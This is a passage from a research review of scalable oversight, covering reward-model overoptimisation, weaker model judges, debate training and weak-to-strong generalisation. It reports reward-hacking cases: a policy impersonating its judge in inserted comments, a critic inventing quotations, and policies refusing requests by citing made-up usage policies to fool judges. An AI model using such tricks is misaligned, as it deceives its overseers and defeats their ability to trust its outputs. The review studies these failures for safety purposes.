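| Qwen3-8B, 49.9% | Qwen3-4B, 45.0% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, 62.7% | Qwen3-4B, 45.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
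| Qwen3-30B, 62.7% | Qwen3-8B, 46.8% | 56.5% | 56.8% |

On search tasks the two methods performed equally well. The largest gain from replay, 2.7 points, came with the teacher closest to its student in accuracy, which contradicts Liao and colleagues' claim that replay helps most when the teacher is far ahead of the student. Replay also trains more on early steps, which may explain some of the gains.

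In the top two rows, the student became more accurate than its teacher, so a teacher can still be useful to a student that is overtaking it. This presumably has a limit. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that directly copying a weaker teacher pulls a strong student down towards the teacher's level. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead transfers the change that reinforcement learning made in a small model.

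Zhang and colleagues train the teacher itself before distillation to continue student texts of random length, rewarding each correct final answer. The teacher's accuracy after half of the student's text rose from 29% to 50%, while its accuracy from scratch fell from 61% to 54%. It got better at handling the student's text but not at mathematics, which suggests that much of the original gap between the two accuracies was not due to a lack of mathematical ability. The student's final accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.3%, compared with only 32.0% when the teacher got the same amount of extra training on solving problems from scratch. Two other teacher-student pairings gained 3.0 and 0.8 points, and without repeated runs the smaller gain could be noise. This remedy too needs known answers, so it can't prepare a teacher for work that nobody can check.

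### Continuing a text and judging it

A teacher that continues from a mistake without correcting it may still be able to point it out. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* tested this on the incorrect answers to problems that the teacher usually solved. The teacher listed the errors in each partial answer without seeing the correct result, and another model that had the result checked the list. Between 73% and 81% of the reported errors were real. This share was about the same for partial answers from which the teacher's continuations almost always failed as for those from which they almost always succeeded.

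The researchers used this to develop a remedy. The teacher lists the errors, this time with access to the correct result. The student then rewrites its answer from the last error onwards, and the teacher scores the rewrite with access to the list. Three quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher's accuracy was 67%, compared with 14% on the original text. The student averaged 54.7% over six benchmarks with this method, compared with 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation.

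A large recoverability gap therefore doesn't imply a high false-positive rate on finished work, because a judge can read the whole answer, solve the problem separately and compare, without having to continue from a bad step. The error test doesn't measure that rate either. It used only incorrect answers and didn't count the errors that the teacher missed, so a teacher that reported one obvious slip and overlooked a fatal flaw would have received a perfect score. Judges that score whole answers need to be tested separately.

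The results carry over even less directly to people. Language models learn by continuing whatever text they receive, but a person who distrusts a proof can put it aside and start again. Arguments can mislead people too, but these results don't measure how often. The closest human tests are Laskey and colleagues' robot-labelling experiments, where the interface caused much of the inconsistency.

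## Reward models retrained as the policy changes

A reward model faces much the same difficulty as a teacher model that scores another model's text. It learns from comparisons between one policy's outputs, and training then moves the policy towards outputs unlike those. Developers usually respond by collecting labels on the new outputs and retraining the reward model. Experiments with simulated raters, whose labels are correct by definition, show the most that this retraining can achieve. The records of companies that trained chat models on real people's choices show the same process with labels that may be wrong.

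### Overoptimisation with a simulated rater

Measuring a small fall in quality takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replace human labelers with a large *gold* reward model. It labels pairs of outputs, a smaller *proxy* reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy's scores. The gold model can then score the policy at any point in training without more human labels. With enough training, the gold score peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

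The distance a policy has moved is its *KL divergence* from the policy it started as. This is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made them. If a typical output has become 1,000 times likelier, the KL divergence is about 6.9. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

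where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55, and by about 400 the policy is no better than before training.

Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from training against the proxy. They exploited it about as much as smaller policies did. The gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, and the gold score peaked at a similar KL divergence.

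None of this requires a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

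### Fresh labels in every round

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on a single set of labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training. In each round, the gold model judged pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and a newly trained proxy supplied the reward for training the policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion.

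In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, provided the policy restarted from its original state each round. This held even when each proxy trained only on the newest batch, which was no larger than the first, so more labels can't explain the improvement. Pooling all the batches worked even better, but it also gave the last proxy four times as much data.

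Most variants gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy's outputs were well outside the proxy's training data. Retraining widens the range of outputs that the reward model scores reliably, but further training still takes the policy outside that range.

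Fresh labels also did little for a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after prolonged training. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average but didn't rescue the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy was the safest choice, but it limits how far the policy can improve because each round has to repeat earlier progress.

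These rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, they would end with a reward model that does not change when developers retrain it on the outputs of the policy trained with it. Repeated retraining converges to such a model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different policy optimal.

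### Old labels with new weights

Collecting new labels takes time and money. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to adapt the reward model without new labels. They assume that a reward model is too simple to match human judgement on every output, so the best fit depends on which outputs it is trained to fit. Training on the original policy's outputs therefore gives the wrong fit for a later policy, even with unlimited labels.

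Their correction gives each old comparison a weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$ are the probabilities that a policy writes the two answers. If the new policy is three times as likely to write one of them and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. After retraining on the weighted data, they also move the anchor of the *KL penalty*, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from some reference policy. The reference is normally the original policy, and they replace it with the latest one.

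On a summarisation task, an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary 62.9% of the time with standard training and 73.6% with the new method, averaged over three runs with a small policy. Gains on a chatbot task were about three or four percentage points. Further single runs on summarisation tested the parts of the method separately.

| Training | Summaries preferred to the reference |
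|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| New anchor, original reward model | 67.5% |
| New anchor and reweighted reward model, two stages | 68.6% |
| New anchor and reweighted reward model, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from moving the anchor, which lets the policy get further from its starting point. The weights had little visible effect. Because raw weights vary wildly, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014 and a weight of a millionth into 0.986. They therefore retrain the reward model on almost the same data as before. Making the exponent thirty times larger didn't consistently improve or worsen the results.

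Reweighting can also only give more weight to answers that are already in the data, and this limit matters more when the new policy is much more capable. If the old policy would write a certain kind of proof once in a million attempts, 100,000 comparisons between its answers will probably contain no such proof to reweight, so somebody has to judge the new policy's outputs.

### What perfect labels hide

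All these simulations treat the gold model's judgments as correct, so the overseer's false-positive rate is zero by construction. The only errors are the reward model's, which fresh labels can reduce. If the policy learned to exploit a weakness in the gold model, the gold score would rise and the experiment would record an improvement.

Wolf and colleagues' gold model was also 17 times the size of the policy it judged. If size indicates capability, the overseer was more capable than the policy, which is the reverse of the case in question. The gold model gave the same verdict every time, and its accuracy, as measured in the results, was no lower on the fourth round's answers than on the first round's. The plateau after three rounds is therefore an optimistic estimate for their labelling scheme, because human raters who struggle with the later outputs would add errors of their own.

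### Anthropic's records

Bai and colleagues, who worked with real raters on Anthropic's 2022 assistant, found that accuracy fell from 74% to 67% across successive sources of data. They also found that a reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, and that accuracy kept dropping as they raised the threshold.

The three explanations from the first section have different implications here. If the data contain too few excellent replies, more labels would fix that. If fine distinctions take more skill, the raters may be struggling too. If two good replies are simply closer in quality, accuracy could fall without anyone getting worse at judging. Under the formula that converts a lead in score into a predicted preference, a lead of 1.05 points corresponds to 74% accuracy and a lead of 0.71 points to 67%, so a modest narrowing of the typical lead could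 produce the entire fall.

Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other only to score it. The two models' scores matched closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward gave the policy higher scores than the other model did. Larger reward models were more robust. Comparing the scores can reveal overoptimisation without new labels, but it detects only errors that a model learned from its own half of the data. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves, so a flaw that they tended to overlook would raise both scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same places.

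In a more direct test, crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy from different points in training. The policy improved, but by considerably less than the reward model's scores predicted. A large part of the discrepancy arose because the training and test conversations differed. In training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the test any of the competing models could have written the earlier replies. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the test conversations, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings but were still too high.

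These problems led Anthropic to collect data from the improving policies, in the weekly loop that the first section describes. To separate the effect of fresh data from that of more data, the researchers trained two policies on equal-sized sets of about 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from the initial model. The other drew equally on the initial model, on filtered outputs and on the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where fresh labels helped even when their number didn't increase. In Anthropic's case, however, the crowdworkers who compared the two policies came from the same pool as those who had supplied the labels.

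### Meta's records

Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. Raters compared replies in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons to nearly 250,000. Before each further round of tuning, Meta gathered new comparisons from the latest models. The raters also recorded how much better the preferred reply was. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs when they rated one reply "significantly better", 67.5% when they rated it "better", 60.9% when they rated it "slightly better", and 54.7% when they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

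As the models improved, the last group made up a growing share of each batch, which lowers average accuracy even if the reward model stays equally accurate within each group. With equal shares of all four groups, the average would be 66%, and with shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it would be 62%. The raters also agreed with one another less on close pairs. Some of those pairs will have been two equally good replies. Others may have contained a real difference that the raters couldn't see, and the label "unsure" covers both.

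*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta project, describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. In static chats they judge the end of a recorded conversation, and in interactive chats they talk to the character themselves and choose at every turn. The table shows how often the reward model made the same choice as the annotators on three successive batches from late 2024, first when trained on data up to the previous batch and then when retrained with the new batch included.

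| New batch | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On new interactive chats, an out-of-date reward model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each retraining brought a large gain with no real loss on earlier batches.

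The reward model from September scored 57.2% on October's static chats, 55.8% on November's and 57.5% on December's. If accuracy depended mainly on how far the new outputs had moved from the old ones, it should have kept falling. Each batch probably had its own peculiarities, which could come from the users' prompts, the annotators or new product features as much as from the policy. Nie and colleagues don't state whether the pairs they tested were absent from the training data. If some were present, memorisation explains part of the rise.

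Version 12 of a commercial Meta product was overoptimised. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual win rate of 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test on real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the 65% limit, and engagement grew again.

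### Agreement with raters and accuracy

Nearly all of these figures measure agreement with raters. Suppose a reward model agrees with its raters on 67% of pairs, and the raters are right on 70%. The reward model could be right on as many as 97% of pairs if it disagrees with them mostly where they are wrong, or on only 37% if it disagrees only where they are right. The records don't show where in that range its accuracy falls, or how often the raters are right. A fall in agreement shows only that something about the data has changed, and if raters made the same kinds of mistakes in every batch, they could be deceived more and more often without agreement falling.

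Using several annotators doesn't guarantee correct labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. An untrained reward model matched the choice of a randomly picked annotator 59.0% of the time, and the best of the trained models of the same type did so 60.2% of the time, so training seemed to achieve almost nothing. On only the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the scores were 66.8% and 71.0%. Unanimous labels are therefore much better for detecting progress. But the pairs that get them are also easier, as the untrained model's higher score suggests, and three people can overlook the same flaw.

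Bai and colleagues' paper includes two comparisons with a standard other than the crowdworkers' judgments. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time. Much of the disagreement may be a difference in taste, since neither group had an answer key. The researchers also tested reward models on comparisons with intended answers. One model was confidently wrong on three of them, each time preferring a detailed but misleading reply to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading reply explained US presidential elections and got the number of electors wrong. People had written these replies, so they were unlike anything in the training data, and the failures could be due to the reward model, the overseers or both.

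Bai and colleagues didn't expect their raters to keep up indefinitely. In their example, the assistant explains the origin of the word "gaol" with small mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. They conclude that raters stop penalising errors once the errors become subtle enough. Meta's tests on live users come closer to an independent check, because engagement was the actual goal and the annotators' choices were only a stand-in for it. That check suits a product meant to keep people chatting, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a user who keeps chatting after a wrong answer would count as a success.

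## Training against a weaker model judge

A language model's verdicts can replace the reward model's scores in training. If this judge is *frozen*, meaning its parameters never change, any rise in its error rate during training must come from changes in the policy's outputs. Experiments with frozen judges can therefore measure how much selection for approval adds to a judge's errors, which the comparison of 15 finished models in the first section did not establish.

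### A fixed judge and a hidden answer key

In most of these experiments, a policy answers a question, usually in mathematics. A judge reads the question and the answer without an answer key, and its verdict becomes the policy's reward. The researchers use the key's gold labels only to measure how often the policy is correct, not to train it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on grade-school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room to reason. After training, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original model accepted 89% of the wrong answers produced after training, compared with 65% of those produced before. When Zhou instead rewarded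 answers that matched the answer key, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the inflation came from rewarding the model's own verdicts.

One measure of how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones is *AUC* (area under the curve), which applies to judges that give scores. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

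The *Matthews correlation coefficient* applies to yes-or-no verdicts:

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of right answers the judge approves, $f$ is its false-positive rate, $p$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $a$ is the share of all answers the judge approves. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.69. If training raises the false-positive rate to 80%, the coefficient drops to 0.14, although 69% of the verdicts are correct.

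The coefficient can also fall when the policy gets better, even if the judge's two approval rates stay the same. In this example, it would be 0.45 if 95% of answers were right. But it only falls from 0.70 to 0.68 as the share of right answers rises from 65% to 75%, so this effect hardly matters in the experiment that follows.

### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, but most later experiments used debaters that had already been trained. An early attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and had to defend the wrong one half of the time. This setup can show whether debate helps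 a judge, but not whether it teaches a policy to give right answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the second question at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and *reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly lower but soon passed the judge's, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

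In the baseline, the policy (Alice) writes a solution after hidden reasoning. The judge reads the solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, the same policy also plays a critic (Bob), who reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. Bob's reward is $1-r$. A third version replaces the judge with the answer key to estimate the best that training could achieve.

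| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the baseline and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the last column, the judge's Matthews correlation, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there. The correlation fell steadily in the baseline but held up much longer under debate.

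The baseline policy learned crude tricks. Alice inserted comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's visible working shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, these tricks did not become common, though Alice still relied on mathematical shortcuts.

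The difference in peak accuracy is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so at any given step she had probably changed less than in the baseline. The slower training could explain part of the delay in exploitation, and the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of the critic.

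Simpler changes did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one, the policy exploited it faster. Solutions in short numbered steps, meant to be easier to check, led to a lower peak and a steeper decline. Critics that did not train alongside Alice did no better than the baseline.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline policy then exploited it faster. One critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from Alice helped more. With the critique and rebuttal, training against the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as training against the standard judge with one critique. The weakened judge's Matthews correlation was lower throughout but declined at a similar rate, and the researchers suspect that this rate matters more than the starting level. Preliminary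 runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

When trained with the answer key, the policy earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. When trained with a judge, the gap was far smaller, because whatever persuaded the judge on one problem tended to work on others. A flaw in the judge may be the same for every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a small number of exploitable problems in the training data could affect the policy's behaviour well beyond those problems.

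### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate gives the policy a second way to deceive the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They expect players trained through debate to eventually exploit the judge unless such rules restrain them.

Even with the limits, Bob was often dishonest. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned reward only when the judge voted against Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and wrote in capitals.

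In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept Bob lying as long as Alice learns to give correct answers, because developers would keep only her first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare him to a motivated defence attorney. They are less comfortable with the word limit, since a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle flaw.

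Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose in both experiments, but in Wells and colleagues' experiment the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. Their policy could already solve most of the problems, so they limited how long it could reason. The two experiments differ in models, difficulty and rules, and nobody has tested which of these differences explains the contrasting results.

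A policy can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose a critic's false objections cut the judge's approval of right answers from 90% to 30%, and of wrong answers from 20% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but they still receive 0.25 more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favors them, though more weakly. A proposer that exploits the judge is more dangerous, because it can make a wrong answer receive as much reward as a right one.

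Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob alone with the answer key, on solutions by a fixed Alice. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so himself, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may be too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too reluctant to change its first assessment, and either problem would limit how much a critic's ability to recognise errors helps the judge.

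### Which judges benefit from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. They compared five pairs of existing models without training any. The stronger model in each pair answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the weaker one judged the answers. In one condition, the stronger model only defended its answer. In the other, a critic based on the same model could agree or disagree with it. The gain from adding the critic is in *macro-F1*, a measure of the judge's accuracy that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

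| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone, stronger model and judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
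| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. The judge's weakness at the task doesn't explain which pairs succeeded. Qwen3-4B was the weakest judge of code and gained nothing, while Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and gained a lot.

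In the successful pairs, the critic lowered the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points without making judges reject many more correct answers. The gain depends partly on the instructions, since a simpler prompt halved it for the first pair. The two conditions are a plausible hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to confirm them. They fit the puzzle results well, because a judge that can't find the rule behind a puzzle may still be able to check whether a proposed rule fits the examples.

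In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven results on questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Weaker models answered each question before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven model judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When identical judges discussed a question, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true of diverse panels.

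### The judge's skill and the capability gap

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and kept the same policy, which lowered the judge's skill and widened the capability gap at the same time. Either change could have sped up the exploitation. If the damage depends on the gap, every improvement in the policy requires a better judge, but if it depends on the judge's own skill, a sufficiently good judge could work for several generations of policies.

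Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion. Wang tested 12 of the possible pairs on grade-school maths problems. The judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first.

Wang measures the depth of exploitation by dividing the rise in the false-positive rate by the largest possible rise. For example, when the smaller policy trained against Qwen2.5-3B, the rate rose from about 27% to 86%. That is 59 of a possible 73 points, or a depth of about 0.8. The table shows this policy's results with seven judges after 150 training steps. The policy's accuracy before training was 33%.

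| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68%, 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62%, 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60%, 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59%, 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60%, 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57%, 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
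| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47%, 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Judges that better separated right from wrong answers before training tended to be exploited less deeply. Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the capability gap and depth was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Size alone predicted depth poorly across model families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths from 0.37 to 0.85.

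Wang had also chosen some pairs in advance for a direct comparison. Qwen2.5-3B was further ahead of the smaller policy than Qwen2.5-7B was of the larger one. Yet the policy exploited half of the available room 3.5 times sooner with the 3B judge, and the final depth was 0.82, compared with 0.41 with the 7B judge. If the gap decided the outcome, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge.

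This is inconclusive evidence that the gap isn't the whole explanation. Wang's measure of the gap is calculated from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, so the two explanations overlap. With 12 pairs that share judges and policies, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

The more serious limit is that this design did not test a judge much weaker than its policy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the remaining pair, the judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was only slightly weaker at the task, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%. There was no sign that this gap had an effect, but a large effect was not possible because the comparison judge already accepted nearly every wrong answer.

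Wang also trained both policies on the true labels. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points, whereas it had shown no detectable improvement with judge rewards. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with true labels, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. But its accuracy with true labels ended at about 32%, so the judges' rewards probably caused the falls in the table.

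The wrong answers the judges accepted were mostly fluent and ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge in the experiment, accepted this answer, scoring it 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang read with the help of an AI agent, 127 first went wrong in how they set up the problem, 54 in arithmetic and 28 in reading the question.

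### Making the judge answer first

A judge that did the sum itself would have caught the error in the pictures problem. Zhou found that it matters whether the judge works out its own answer before using the policy's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject it when in doubt still left a false-positive rate of 72% on the trained policy's wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer first cut the rate to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was in view throughout. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, but seeing an answer first had made it more likely to agree. Training against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer produced no exploitation in three runs.

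Other judges gave much weaker protection. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers, and a panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Wang found less transfer between judges. A Llama judge rarely accepted errors that had got past the weakest Qwen judge, but it sometimes accepted errors that had got past the stronger Qwen judges.

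Having the judge answer first works only if it can solve the problem. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate is at most its own error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. This limit was 7% for Zhou's judge. For a judge like Kenton and colleagues', which solves 66% of the problems, the limit is at least a third if the policy's mistakes fall on problems of average difficulty or harder. Such a judge would also reject right answers to problems it got wrong, so a policy would get no reward for solving problems its judge can't.

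Zhou observed this dependence on programming problems, where the policy made 16 attempts and the judge picked one. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own program first, the gap between its approval rate and the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

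### Tasks without an answer key

Writing and open-ended advice have no single answer that a judge could work out first, and no answer key that researchers could hide. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows Gao and colleagues' design. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, is the gold judge, and smaller judges are the proxies that reward the policy.

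When policies trained against judges that didn't reason, the judge's score rose while the gold score fell, which is the usual pattern. Judges that reasoned before scoring had learned from the large model's written reasoning, and policies trained against them earned very high gold scores. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to deceive the gold judge too. Typically, the trained model refused the request, cited a usage policy it had made up for the purpose, and then declared the refusal appropriate. This strategy also fooled GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 judged a creative-writing benchmark, it preferred the output of one such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

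This policy was far less capable than either of the models it deceived, so being more capable than the policy doesn't guarantee that an overseer won't be deceived. Ordinary tests of the judges did little to reveal the problem. On a fixed set of outputs, the judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, yet training against them produced very different policies.

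Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that future debate experiments on such tasks could use a stronger model, kept out of training, instead of the answer key. Liu and colleagues used their gold judge this way, and it scored the made-up refusals as a success.

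## Training on weak or easy labels

Better judges, critics and fresh labels are all meant to make the overseer's verdicts more accurate. Another approach is to assume that the overseer will misjudge the hardest outputs, and to train a strong model on labels that are partly wrong or cover only easy cases. The hope is that the model will still behave correctly where the labels are wrong or missing. This could work if the model has already learned to tell good work from bad during *pretraining*, its initial training on large amounts of text, because the labels would then only have to bring out that ability.

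### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in the overseer's place.

1. They trained the small model on gold labels for a task, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much larger model on these weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find the best it could do.

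*Weak-to-strong generalisation* means that the student in step 2 becomes more accurate than the teacher that labelled its data. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how much more accurate:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

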